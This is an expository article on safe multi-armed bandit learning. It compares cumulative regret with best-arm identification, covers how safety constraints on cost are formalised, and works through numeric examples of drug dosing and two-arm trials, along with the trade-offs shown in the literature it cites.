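# Cumulative regret and best-arm identification as goals for safe bandit learning

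## The safe bandit problem and its two goals

In each round of a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner picks one option, called an arm, from a set and receives a noisy numerical reward from it. The learner does not see the rewards the other arms would have given. The name comes from slot machines, but the model began in medicine. *Learning the Distribution with Largest Mean* (Kaufmann and Garivier, 2017) traces it to Thompson's work in the 1930s on a doctor who has several treatments for one symptom, does not know how well any of them works, and can find out only by treating patients. Companies now use bandit methods to choose web pages, advertisements and recommendations.

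The safe bandit problem adds a second noisy number to each trial, the cost, which measures how risky or harmful the choice was. For example, a drug that relieves a symptom also has side effects, and a phone notification that brings a customer back to an app also makes them more likely to switch notifications off. The learner is given a limit on the average cost but not told which actions stay within it, so it has to learn the actions' rewards and costs from the same trials.

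### Rewards, costs and the threshold

An action is whatever the learner can choose in a round. It may be a bare arm, or an arm together with a level, such as a drug and its dose. Write $r(a)$ for the mean reward of action $a$, $c(a)$ for its mean cost and $\tau$ for the threshold. An action is safe if $c(a) \le \tau$, and the best safe action is

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; r(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(a) \le \tau .$$

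Two gaps determine how hard a problem is. The value gap $r(a^*) - r(a)$ is the mean reward that the learner gives up by playing $a$ instead of the best safe action $a^*$. The safety gap is the distance between $c(a)$ and $\tau$. An action with a negative value gap must be unsafe, because no safe action has a higher mean reward than $a^*$.

Suppose every action the learner plays must be safe. In the first round the learner has no data, so if every action might have a mean cost above the threshold, it cannot be sure that its first choice is safe. Waiting does not help, because the learner observes an action's cost only by playing it. The learner therefore needs a starting action that is known in advance to be safe. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, call this knowledge "absolutely necessary" when the constraint holds from the first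 round. *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2026), which treats a quantum version of the problem, also gives the learner a known safe action, along with a small ball of safe actions around it.

A safe starting action is not enough. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that if the arms are unrelated, the learner learns nothing about the cost of the others however often it plays the safe one, so the first pull of any other arm is still a gamble. To connect the safe action to the others, they require that the learner can also choose any point on the straight line between the safe action and any other action, which lets it approach a risky action in small steps. Drug doses work this way, since a small dose shows how harmful the drug is per unit, and hence roughly what a slightly larger dose would do.

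Some papers derive the starting action from other prior knowledge. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) assumes a known bound on the size of the unknown parameters, so that sufficiently small actions are safe even in the worst case. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) notes that a dose of zero does no harm, and uses similar bounds to work out an interval of doses that are safe on the first day. Both still rely on knowing a bound in advance. For example, if toxicologists already know that no candidate drug does more than 10 units of harm per unit of dose, and the limit is 1 unit of harm, then a dose of 0.1 is safe for all of them.

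### Three drugs

Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2021), in *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints*, study a dosing trial of this kind. In each round the experimenter picks a drug $i$ and a dose $x$, and observes noisy measurements of the benefit $x\theta_i$ and the harm $x\mu_i$. The benefit per unit $\theta_i$ and the harm per unit $\mu_i$ are unknown. The largest safe dose is $\tau/\mu_i$, and the largest benefit the drug can safely give is $\tau\theta_i/\mu_i$.

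A small hypothetical example of this model has three drugs, a harm limit of 1, and a safe starting dose of 0.1 for each drug.

| Drug | Benefit per unit | Harm per unit | Benefit at dose 0.1 | Harm at dose 0.1 | Largest safe dose | Best safe benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

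The best safe action is drug A at dose 1. At the starting dose, A and C give the same benefit and B gives slightly less. But their harms differ, and harm limits how far each dose can rise. Drug B is only a tenth weaker than A per unit, yet at the largest safe dose of each drug, B gives 0.4 less benefit than A, and C gives 0.8 less.

### Two goals

The experimenter's goal in such a trial should depend on who suffers from the bad choices. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) contrasts two trials. When the disease is severe, the people in the trial are the patients the doctor is trying to cure, so every wrong treatment matters. When a company compares formulas for a skin cream, the test phase is separate from the sale, so only the quality of the product it finally sells matters.

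The severe disease calls for small cumulative regret. If the learner plays $a_1, \dots, a_T$ over $T$ rounds, its cumulative regret is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big( r(a^*) - r(a_t) \big).$$

The formula uses mean rewards, so the regret depends on the choices of drug and dose, not on any patient's luck. A hundred patients on the starting dose of drug A add 90 to the regret, and a hundred on the largest safe dose of drug B add 40. Amani and colleagues require, at minimum, that a method's $R_T/T$ shrink to zero, which means that the average patient eventually does about as well as under the best safe action.

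For the skin cream, the learner experiments for $T$ rounds and then recommends an action $\hat a_T$. Its simple regret is the loss from that one recommendation:

$$s_T = r(a^*) - r(\hat a_T).$$

The recommendation need not be the action the learner played last, or even the one it played most.

Best-arm identification asks a blunter question, namely whether the recommended arm is the right one. It comes in two forms. With fixed confidence, the experimenter sets a tolerated error probability $\delta$ and the learner chooses when to stop. If $N$ is the number of trials it has used by then, the aim is

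$$\Pr(\hat a_N = a^*) \ge 1 - \delta \quad \text{with } \mathbb{E}[N] \text{ as small as possible},$$

and $\mathbb{E}[N]$ is the sample complexity. With a fixed budget, the number of trials $T$ is set in advance and the aim is

$$\text{to make } \Pr(\hat a_T \ne a^*) \text{ as small as possible}.$$

Bian and Tan (2025), in *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget*, study the safe version of the budgeted problem with a known threshold on mean cost. The learner errs if it names either an unsafe arm or a safe but inferior one. In the dosing trial, Wang and colleagues ask the learner to identify only the best drug, not its exact dose, because the experimenter can find the dose afterwards by continuing with that drug.

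Identification treats all wrong answers equally, while simple regret weights each one by how much reward it loses. In the three-drug case, a wrong answer loses 0.4 or 0.8 if the doctor then gives the drug at its largest safe dose. A method that errs at most 5% of the time therefore has an expected simple regret of at most 0.04. This conversion works only when the recommendation is safe, because an unsafe action can have a higher reward than $a^*$ and so negative simple regret. A safe learner's answer must therefore be checked for safety as well as reward.

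The two goals also require different components. A method for small regret needs only a sampling rule, which chooses the next action from the results so far. *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification* (Shang, Barlier and colleagues, 2023) divides an identification method into a sampling rule, a stopping rule that determines when the evidence is sufficient, and a decision rule that chooses the arm to recommend. SafeBAI-Linear, Wang and colleagues' algorithm for the dosing trial, stops when it has eliminated every drug but one, and recommends that drug. With a fixed budget, the stopping rule is trivial because the trial ends when the budget runs out, but the learner must still recommend an arm.

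### Confidence intervals and the certified safe set

Both kinds of method need to know how far their estimates can be trusted. After $n$ trials of an arm, the average result lies near the true mean, and a confidence interval says how near. For noise of scale $\sigma$ (technically, noise whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$), Kaufmann and Garivier give an upper limit for the mean at round $t$:

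$$\text{average} + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\log(t/\delta)}{n}} .$$

The true mean exceeds this value with probability at most $\delta$, and a matching lower limit holds by symmetry. The logarithm includes $t$ because the learner uses earlier results to decide how often to try each arm, which makes $n$ random. Because of the square root, halving the width takes about four times as many trials.

A learner can judge an action optimistically, by the best value in such an interval, or pessimistically, by the worst. Optimism leads the learner to try actions it knows little about. Methods that must stay safe in every round commonly use optimism for reward and pessimism for cost.

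In the drug example, pessimism about harm limits the dose until the experimenter has more data. Suppose that enough patients have taken the starting dose of 0.1 to estimate each drug's mean harm at that dose to within 0.05, and that the estimates equal the true means. Harm per unit is harm divided by dose, so its margin of error is ten times wider, 0.5. Drug A might then do as much as 1.5 units of harm per unit of dose, so the largest dose known to be safe is $1/1.5$, or 0.67. The same calculation gives 0.5 for drug B and 0.18 for drug C. If the experimenter now gives drug A at 0.67 to an equally large group, the margin on its harm per unit falls to 0.075 and the permitted dose rises to 0.93. The same error in measured harm produces a smaller error in harm per unit at a larger dose, so each safe increase makes the next one easier to justify.

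Most work on safe bandits uses a more general model, the linear bandit, in which each action is a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers. The mean reward is the inner product $\langle x, \theta \rangle$ and the mean cost is $\langle x, \mu \rangle$, where $\theta$ and $\mu$ are unknown vectors. A trial of one action gives information about every other action that is not orthogonal to it. The three drugs are a special case with $d = 3$, where each action has its dose in one coordinate and zeros in the other two, so a trial of drug A gives no information about drug B.

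With several unknown numbers the interval becomes a region, the confidence set. The learner fits $\mu$ to the observed costs by regularised least squares, which gives an estimate $\hat\mu_t$, and keeps every parameter vector close to it:

$$C_t = \{ v : \| v - \hat\mu_t \|_{A_t} \le \beta_t \}, \qquad A_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s<t} x_s x_s^\top .$$

The matrix $A_t$ records which directions the learner has tried ($\lambda$ is a small positive constant that keeps the fit stable), and the norm $\|v\|_{A_t} = \sqrt{v^\top A_t v}$ measures distance more strictly in directions with more data. The set is therefore an ellipsoid, narrow where the learner has sampled a lot and long where it has not. The radius comes from a theorem that Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, proved and that most later papers reuse. In its common form,

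$$\beta_t = \sigma \sqrt{d \log \frac{1 + (t-1)L^2/\lambda}{\delta}} + \sqrt{\lambda}\, S,$$

where $L$ bounds the length of any action and $S$ the length of $\mu$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ the true $\mu$ lies in $C_t$ in all rounds at once. The words "all rounds at once" matter a good deal for safety, since a guarantee that held separately in each round could still fail somewhere in a long trial.

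The certified safe set contains the actions that are safe under every parameter vector in the confidence set:

$$\{ x : \langle x, v \rangle \le \tau \text{ for all } v \in C_t \} = \{ x : \langle x, \hat\mu_t \rangle + \beta_t \|x\|_{A_t^{-1}} \le \tau \}.$$

The right-hand form follows because the worst $v$ in the ellipsoid raises the cost of $x$ above its estimate by exactly $\beta_t \|x\|_{A_t^{-1}}$. The learner can check an action by adding this safety margin to its estimated cost, and the margin shrinks as data accumulate in the direction of $x$. Whenever the confidence set contains the true parameter, every action in the certified set is safe. Safe-LUCB, the algorithm of Amani and colleagues, chooses actions optimistically from this set.

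The certified set is smaller than the true safe set and may leave out the best safe action. It always does in the three-drug case, because drug A at dose 1 does exactly 1 unit of harm on average, and even a small margin for error keeps the certified dose below 1.

### Four meanings of "safe"

Authors who write about safe bandits do not all promise the same thing. The strictest common promise is round-by-round safety,

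$$\Pr\big( c(a_t) \le \tau \text{ for every round } t \big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

which one can combine with either goal. It constrains the mean cost of each action, which is less protection than it sounds. Drug A at dose 1 satisfies it, yet if the noise is symmetric, half the patients suffer more harm than the limit. Dragazis and Pacchiano therefore constrain the realised cost of each trial, in a model where the noise grows with the dose. If that noise has scale 0.5 per unit of dose, their condition for keeping at least 95% of patients within the limit cuts the permitted dose of drug A from 1 to about 0.45.

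A looser promise allows violations and counts them. The usual total is

$$V_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\big(0,\; c(a_t) - \tau\big),$$

and the learner tries to keep both $V_T$ and its regret small. The maximum with zero stops safe rounds from paying for unsafe ones. Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, show with two arms what happens if only the average cost has to respect the limit. One arm has reward 1/2 and risk 0, the other reward 1 and risk 1. With a limit of 0.2 and a thousand patients, the best plan under the average rule gives the dangerous arm to 200 of them. Chen and colleagues instead charge each round the larger of its value gap and its excess risk, so every use of the dangerous arm costs 0.8, whatever its reward.

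In other problems the experiments themselves can do no harm, and only the final answer has to be safe. Cai and Kandasamy (2025), in *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility*, take drug discovery as their example, where scientists measure potency, solubility and toxicity in separate experiments and want the most potent compound that passes the other tests. The learner may also answer that no compound passes. Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning with Safety Constraints*, put the requirement on the returned arm $\hat a$ as

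$$\Pr\big( r(\hat a) \ge r(a^*) - \epsilon \;\text{ and }\; c(\hat a) \le \tau + \epsilon \big) \ge 1 - \delta .$$

The tolerance $\epsilon$ applies to the safety limit too, so an arm slightly over the threshold counts as acceptable. This tolerance is needed because the number of trials required to tell which side of the threshold an arm lies on grows as the inverse square of its safety gap, and no number of trials is enough for an arm exactly on the threshold.

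The last meaning does without a separate cost. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its website but cannot afford, at any moment, to have lost more than 10% of the revenue that its present site would have earned. If the present site, the baseline, has mean reward $r_0$ per round, the requirement is

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} r(a_s) \ge (1-\alpha)\, r_0\, t \quad \text{for every round } t,$$

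with $\alpha = 0.1$ in this case. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) carries the same rule over to linear bandits. Here no action is safe or unsafe in itself. Each round on the baseline saves up $\alpha r_0$, and the learner may spend the savings on experiments, so a company that tolerates a 10% loss can afford one completely worthless trial after nine ordinary rounds.

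## Why low regret and quick identification call for different sampling

Without a safety limit, the best arm $a^*$ is simply the one with the highest mean reward, and the only harm a trial can do is to give up some reward. The two goals already conflict in this simpler problem. A learner finds out that an arm is worse than $a^*$ by pulling it, and cumulative regret charges for each of those pulls. Write $\Delta_a = r(a^*) - r(a)$ for the value gap of arm $a$ and $N_a(T)$ for the number of times the learner pulls it in $T$ rounds. The expected regret is then

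$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] = \sum_a \Delta_a\, \mathbb{E}[N_a(T)] .$$

Pulls of the best arm cost nothing, so low regret comes down to pulling the worse arms rarely.

### How rarely a learner can pull the worse arms

Lai and Robbins found the limit in 1985. Their bound, for which Kaufmann and Garivier give a short modern proof, covers any learner whose regret grows more slowly than every power of $T$ on every problem. The condition excludes a learner that always plays the first arm, which has no regret if that arm happens to be the best and a great deal otherwise. For every other arm $a$, the bound requires

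$$\liminf_{T \to \infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)]}{\log T} \ge \frac{1}{D(r(a), r(a^*))} .$$

Here $D(r, r')$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reward distributions with means $r$ and $r'$. It measures the average evidence one pull gives against the mean $r'$ when the true mean is $r$. For normal rewards with standard deviation $\sigma$, it equals $(r-r')^2/(2\sigma^2)$.

The proof compares the true problem with a second one that differs only in arm $a$, whose mean is slightly above that of $a^*$. In the true problem, a low-regret learner almost always pulls $a$ fewer than $T/2$ times. In the second problem, so few pulls of $a$ would result in regret proportional to $T$, so a low-regret learner can pull $a$ that rarely only with a probability of roughly $1/T$. Only pulls of $a$ provide evidence about which problem the learner faces. Separating a probability near 1 from one near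 $1/T$ takes $\log T$ units of evidence, and each pull of $a$ supplies $D(r(a), r(a^*))$ units.

Multiplying each suboptimal arm's minimum number of pulls by its gap and summing gives a lower bound on regret of $\sum_{a \ne a^*} \Delta_a / D(r(a), r(a^*))$ times $\log T$. The kl-UCB algorithm reaches this lower bound for large $T$. It computes an upper confidence bound for each arm and pulls the arm with the highest one. For normal rewards, the upper confidence bound is essentially the arm's average reward plus $\sigma\sqrt{2\log t / N_a}$. The $\log t$ term slowly raises the bound of an arm that isn't being pulled, so the learner returns to it at longer and longer intervals.

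### What quick identification requires

An identification learner with fixed confidence has to rule out every set of means under which some other arm would be best. Suppose it gives each arm $a$ a share $w_a$ of its trials. Garivier and Kaufmann proved that any method with error probability at most $\delta$ needs

$$\mathbb{E}[N] \ge n^* \, \mathrm{kl}(\delta, 1-\delta), \qquad \frac{1}{n^*} = \max_{w} \; \min_{r' :\, a^*(r') \ne a^*} \; \sum_a w_a\, D(r(a), r'(a)),$$

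where $\mathrm{kl}(\delta, 1-\delta)$ is close to $\log(1/\delta)$ when $\delta$ is small. The minimum picks out the false set of means $r'$ that the data would refute most slowly, and the maximum picks the shares that refute it fastest. No optimal share can be zero. If the learner never pulled an arm, a false account could raise that arm's mean as far as it liked and no data would contradict it. Every arm therefore keeps a constant fraction of the trials, whereas under a regret-optimal method the fraction for each worse arm shrinks towards zero like $\log T / T$.

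With two normal arms of equal variance, the best shares are a half each and $n^* = 8\sigma^2/\Delta^2$. With more arms they are usually far from even. Kaufmann and Garivier give a range for normal arms,

$$2\sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{\Delta_{\min}^2} + \sum_{a \ne a^*} \frac{1}{\Delta_a^2}\Big) \;\le\; n^* \;\le\; 4\sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{\Delta_{\min}^2} + \sum_{a \ne a^*} \frac{1}{\Delta_a^2}\Big),$$

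whereas even sampling of $K$ arms needs $4\sigma^2 K/\Delta_{\min}^2$. Take ten arms with $\sigma = 1$, where one rival trails the best by 0.1 and the other eight trail by 0.5. The range is 464 to 928, and even sampling needs 4,000. Most of the trials should go to the two leading arms.

The learner does not know the gaps, so it cannot compute the shares in advance. Garivier and Kaufmann's Track-and-Stop algorithm computes them from its current estimates and pulls the arm furthest behind its share. It also pulls any arm it has tried fewer than about $\sqrt{t}$ times, since a few unlucky early results could otherwise leave a good arm with almost no share. It stops once the data fit the estimated means much better than any set of means with a different best arm. Its sample complexity matches the lower bound as $\delta$ shrinks. Kaufmann and Garivier show one run of 1,408 rounds in which Track-and-Stop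 pulled the near-best arms more often than kl-UCB did and ended with tighter confidence intervals for them.

### Two arms and 10,000 rounds

If two arms have normal rewards with variance 1 and means 0.5 apart, one pull of the worse arm supplies $0.5^2/2 = 0.125$ units of evidence. The Lai–Robbins bound is therefore $\log(10{,}000)/0.125$, or about 74 pulls in $T = 10{,}000$ rounds. Each pull adds 0.5 to the regret, for a total of about 37. Together the pulls supply 9.2 units of evidence, so the chance of naming the wrong arm at the end is of the order of $\exp(-9.2)$, which is about 1 in 10,000, or $1/T$. More generally, Zhong, Cheung and Tan (2023), in *Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification*, cite a textbook result that any learner with asymptotically optimal regret errs with probability at least of order $1/T$.

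A learner that splits the 10,000 rounds evenly pulls the worse arm 5,000 times and has a regret of 2,500. The difference between its two sample averages has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/5000} = 0.02$, so it picks the wrong arm only if that difference is off by at least 25 standard deviations. The probability of such an error is below $\exp(-25^2/2)$, which is about $\exp(-312)$.

| Plan | Trials | Pulls of the worse arm | Regret | Bound on the error |
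|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret-optimal | 10,000 | 74 | 37 | about 1/10,000 |
| Even sampling | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 | exp(−312) |
| Even sampling, stopped early | 295 | 147 | 74 | about 1/10,000 |

An error of $\exp(-312)$ is far smaller than anyone needs, so the last row is the more practical comparison. A learner that samples evenly and stops after 295 trials has the same error bound as the regret-optimal learner after 10,000 trials, but twice the regret. Kaufmann and Garivier report the same factor of two for a learner that explores first and then plays the winning arm for the remaining rounds.

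The 74 pulls are a guide rather than a strict minimum at $T = 10{,}000$, because the Lai–Robbins bound is asymptotic. Kaufmann and Garivier warn that real learners often have much less regret than the formula gives, because the formula becomes accurate only when $T$ is so large that any sensible method has already found the best arm.

### Smaller cumulative regret, larger simple regret

Low cumulative regret gives some assurance about the final recommendation. If the learner recommends an arm drawn at random from its own past pulls, its expected simple regret equals $\mathbb{E}[R_T]/T$, which is 0.0037 for the regret-optimal learner above. But Bubeck and colleagues proved that low cumulative regret also limits how small the simple regret can be, whatever rule the learner uses to recommend an arm.

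Suppose a learner guarantees $\mathbb{E}[R_T] \le C\,\psi(T)$ on every problem whose rewards are successes and failures, where $C$ may depend on the problem but $\psi$ may not. Take any three or more such arms with different success rates, all below 1, and let $\Delta$ be the gap between the best two. Then for some ordering of the arms there is a constant $C'$ with

$$\mathbb{E}[s_T] \ge \frac{\Delta}{2}\, e^{-C' \psi(T)} .$$

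If the guaranteed regret grows like $\log T$, the right-hand side is a power of $T$, so the simple regret cannot shrink faster than polynomially. If the learner accepts regret proportional to $T$, the theorem allows exponentially small simple regret, and sampling all arms equally often achieves this. If the learner then recommends the arm with the highest average reward, its simple regret is at most $\sum_a \Delta_a \exp(-\Delta_a^2 \lfloor T/K \rfloor)$.

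The proof turns on a piece of bad luck in which the best arm and the worst arm both return nothing but failures.

1. An arm that has only ever failed looks exactly like an arm that always fails. In a problem where it really did always fail, the regret guarantee would limit the learner to about $\psi(T)$ pulls of it, up to a constant.
2. With so few pulls, an unbroken run of failures is not very unlikely. For a best arm with success rate $p$, its probability is at least $(1-p)$ raised to a multiple of $\psi(T)$, and a similar bound holds for the worst arm.
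3. When both runs occur, the data contain nothing that distinguishes the best arm from the worst. If the two arms swapped places, the learner would see the same results and make the same recommendation, so in at least one of the two orderings it misses the best arm at least half the time.
4. Each miss costs at least $\Delta$. Multiplying this by the half and by the two probabilities gives the bound.

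The theorem has to allow for reordering because a learner that always recommends the first arm is sometimes right by chance.

Bubeck and colleagues stress that the result matters for large $T$. With a moderate number of trials, a regret-minimising method that recommends its most-played arm can have smaller simple regret than even sampling. For example, with 100 arms and 1,000 trials, even sampling pulls each arm ten times, including arms that already looked very poor after three pulls. In the worst case over all problems, both approaches have simple regret of order $\sqrt{K/T}$, up to logarithmic factors.

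### The price of reliability with a fixed budget

The constants $C$ and $C'$ in that theorem have no stated values, so it does not tell an experimenter how much regret a given error rate costs. Zhong and colleagues supply the numbers. Their example is a company that can run a fixed number of vaccine tests, wants to find the best candidate, and also wants to protect the people in the trial. Suppose a method's error is at most $e^{-\phi}/4$ on every problem with $K$ arms, outcomes between 0 and 1, and a smallest gap of at least $\Delta$. Then on some of these problems its regret is at least

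$$\phi \cdot \frac{K-1}{8\Delta} .$$

With ten vaccines and a gap of 0.1, an error probability of 1 in 1,000 requires a regret of at least 62, and 1 in 10,000 requires at least 88. Each further tenfold cut in the error probability adds another 26 to this minimum. For the error probability to shrink exponentially in $T$, regret must grow in proportion to $T$. If regret grows only as $\log T$, the error probability can fall only as a power of $T$.

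Their algorithm, BoBW-lil'UCB($\gamma$), lets the experimenter choose a point on this trade-off. (The first part of the name stands for "best of both worlds", the second for the law of the iterated logarithm, which sets the width of its confidence bounds.) In each round it pulls the arm with the highest value of

$$\text{average} + \text{constant} \times \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{N_a} \log\frac{\log N_a}{\gamma}},$$

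and after $T$ rounds it recommends the arm with the best average. A small $\gamma$ widens the bounds and sends the learner back to arms it has rarely tried. The regret is at most of order $\sigma^2\sum_a \log(1/\gamma)/\Delta_a + TK\gamma$, and once $T$ is large enough the error is at most of order $K\gamma$. Setting $\gamma = (\log T)/T$ brings the regret close to the Lai–Robbins rate. Making $\gamma$ as small as the budget permits makes the error exponentially small.

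If all the worse arms have the same gap, the upper and lower bounds on regret nearly match, so no algorithm can improve on the trade-off by much. But the smallest $\gamma$ that the error bound permits depends on the gaps, which the experimenter does not know in practice. The useful range of $\gamma$ can also require a long trial. With 256 arms, one succeeding half the time and the rest 45% of the time, Zhong and colleagues show that this range is non-empty for trials of at least a million rounds.

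### Tests that stop when the answer is clear

With a fixed budget, the regret and the error are measured over the same $T$ rounds, so keeping regret low limits how fast the error can shrink. *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (2026) finds that fixed-budget identification is harder than fixed-confidence identification by at most logarithmic factors. But the conflict with regret is milder under fixed confidence, because the learner stops incurring regret when it stops testing. In the two-arm table, stopping early reduced the regret from 2,500 to 74. The regret is still a factor of two above that of the regret-optimal learner, and research on fixed confidence examines how much a better sampling rule can reduce this gap.

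An ordinary regret-minimising rule keeps regret low but may never reach a decision. *Bridging the gap between regret minimization and best arm identification* (Degenne, Nedelec and colleagues, 2019) explains why and offers a simple fix for A/B tests, in which a company compares two versions of a website. An upper-confidence-bound rule always pulls the arm with the higher upper bound, which keeps the two upper bounds level. If the learner uses the same confidence intervals to decide when to stop, the intervals keep overlapping and it cannot decide. The paper's algorithm, UCB$_\alpha$, therefore uses two widths. It pulls the arm with the higher value of the average plus $\alpha\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the usual confidence width and $\alpha > 1$, but it stops as soon as the narrower intervals, average plus or minus $\varepsilon$, no longer overlap. As data accumulate, the upper bounds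 of the wide intervals stay level while the narrow intervals separate.

Until the test ends, the better arm receives at most about $\big(\frac{\alpha+1}{\alpha-1}\big)^2$ times as many pulls as the worse one, which is 9 times for $\alpha = 2$ and 441 times for $\alpha = 1.1$. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the bound on regret falls to $8\sigma^2\log(1/\delta)/\Delta$, half the corresponding figure for even sampling, while the bound on the decision time goes to infinity. As $\alpha$ grows, the rule approaches even sampling. Both regret figures are upper bounds, so they don't establish which method has less regret. In simulations with two normal arms, however, a small $\alpha$ gave lower regret and later decisions than even sampling.

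Zhong and colleagues compared their algorithm with UCB$_\alpha$ on simulated arms, on 22 films from a ratings database, and on 109 compounds tested against an enzyme. Their algorithm had lower regret and used fewer rounds, and both methods were wrong less than 1% of the time. The comparison favours their fixed-budget method, as they partly concede, because UCB$_\alpha$ has to collect enough evidence to guarantee an error rate below 1% on any problem, whereas they ran their own method for a preset time and counted its errors afterwards.

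### Identification with minimal regret

Yang, Tan and Jin (2026), in *Best Arm Identification with Minimal Regret*, made the regret before stopping the quantity to minimise, still with an error of at most $\delta$. They proved that every such method satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[R_N] \ge \mathrm{kl}(\delta, 1-\delta) \sum_{a \ne a^*} \frac{\Delta_a}{D(r(a), r(a^*))} .$$

The sum is the Lai–Robbins constant, with $\log(1/\delta)$ in effect taking the place of $\log T$. The match is surprising because one bound requires a bounded error probability and the other requires low regret on every problem. But neither bound counts pulls of the best arm, so a learner can in principle estimate that arm's mean as precisely as it likes. It then needs only enough pulls of each worse arm to show that the arm's mean lies below that known value.

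Knowing the best mean precisely takes time, which leads to an impossibility result. Any method whose regret reaches the lower bound as $\delta \to 0$ must use a number of trials that grows strictly faster than $\log(1/\delta)$. The two normal arms with a gap of 0.5 show where the trials go. If the learner expects to pull the best arm $x$ times and the worse arm $y$ times, the false account that is hardest to refute places both means at the same point in between, and refuting it requires

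$$\frac{xy}{x+y} \cdot \frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2} \ge \mathrm{kl}(\delta, 1-\delta) .$$

In multiples of $\log(1/\delta)$, and for small $\delta$, the cheapest combinations are these:

| Pulls of the worse arm | Pulls of the best arm | Total trials | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 32 | 8 |
| 10 | 40 | 50 | 5 |
| 9 | 72 | 81 | 4.5 |
| 8.1 | 648 | 656 | 4.05 |
| 8 | no finite number | – | 4 |

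Lengthening the trial from 32 to 50 removes three quarters of the avoidable regret, and only the last few per cent require a very long trial. These figures are lower limits on trial length. Yang and colleagues leave open how closely an algorithm can approach them when its regret may exceed the minimum by a set factor.

In a two-arm problem with normally distributed rewards, the sample-optimal method has at most twice the minimal regret. With success-or-failure rewards, this multiple can be much larger. Yang and colleagues consider two arms with success rates $1-p$ and $p$. Sampling both arms equally is again the quickest way to identify the better one, but the ratio of its regret to the minimum is about 3.5 at $p = 0.01$ and grows without bound as $p$ approaches zero.

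Their algorithm, Double KL-UCB, computes two upper confidence bounds for each arm. The first, with an evidence level of $3\log t$, is close to the one in kl-UCB, and the arm that maximises it is the leader. The second uses the larger level $\log(2Kt^2/\delta)$, and the arm that maximises it among the rest is the challenger. A biased coin then decides which of the two to pull, with the challenger's probability set at

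$$\min\Big\{ \frac{1}{\log\log(1/\delta)}, \; \frac12 \Big\} .$$

The learner stops when the leader's lower confidence bound exceeds the challenger's upper bound. If it only pulled the leader, it would gather evidence about the other arms so slowly that identification would take on the order of $1/\delta$ trials. Occasionally pulling the challenger brings the number of trials below $\log(1/\delta)\,(\log\log(1/\delta))^2$, and these pulls become rare enough as $\delta$ shrinks that the regret still matches the lower bound.

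This guarantee has little bearing on the error rates that experimenters usually choose. The double logarithm exceeds 2 only when $\delta$ is below about 0.0006, so at $\delta = 0.01$ the learner pulls the challenger half the time. Even at $\delta = 10^{-10}$ the challenger's probability is about a third. The experiments are consistent with this. On one problem with five arms and another with two, Double KL-UCB often had lower regret than Track-and-Stop and used more trials, but at larger values of $\delta$ the standard version did not always have lower regret. Dividing the challenger's probability by a further factor of 5 corrected this.

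In *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy*, Huang (2026) studies how to test whether a compressed record of past observations is good enough for a task, and counts the performance lost to each test in the same way.

### When a pull carries more information

In the problems above, each pull yields one number, and how informative that number is depends only on the gaps. Two recent papers study problems where this does not hold, which changes the conflict between low regret and quick identification.

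Xue, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Lower Bound*, study lexicographic bandits, where each pull returns several rewards in order of priority. One arm beats another if it has the higher mean on the first reward where they differ, so mean rewards of (5, 5, 2) beat (5, 4, 8). They assume that an arm can gain at most $\lambda$ over the best arm on a lower-priority reward for each unit it gives up on a higher-priority one. Suppose arm A trails arm B by 0.01 on the first reward and by 0.5 on the second, and $\lambda = 1$. Telling them apart by the first reward alone takes on the order of $1/0.01^2 = 10{,}000$ pulls. But if A were the best arm, B's lead of 0.5 on the second reward would mean that B trails A by at least 0.5 on the first, and a few dozen pulls can rule that out.

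The algorithm LexElim-In uses all the rewards in this way to eliminate arms, and its regret and sample complexity are both below the lower bounds for single-reward problems. This is possible because each pull yields more data and the assumption about $\lambda$ makes the data more informative. Discarding a bad arm sooner helps with both goals. However, the model does not capture a safety limit. If safety has first priority, the learner must find the safest arm, even when a slightly riskier one is well within the limit and far more rewarding.

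*Learning What to Recommend* (Liu, Bakhtiari and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting in which the goals diverge further. In a logistic bandit, each trial succeeds or fails, and the success probability is an S-shaped function of a linear score $z$. Near the top of the curve almost every trial succeeds, so the results reveal little about the score. The information from one trial is proportional to the curve's slope, $1/(2 + e^z + e^{-z})$. At a success rate of 50% the slope is 1/4, and at 99.3% it is about 1/150. One trial of an arm that succeeds half the time can therefore give almost 40 times as much information about a shared unknown parameter as one trial of an arm that nearly always succeeds.

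To keep cumulative regret low, a learner has to avoid arms that are informative but give low rewards, while a learner judged only on its final recommendation can use its whole sampling budget on them. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, adding such arms sharply reduced the number of rounds that pure-exploration methods needed to reach a simple regret of 0.01. Methods designed for cumulative regret avoided these arms and so did not benefit from them.

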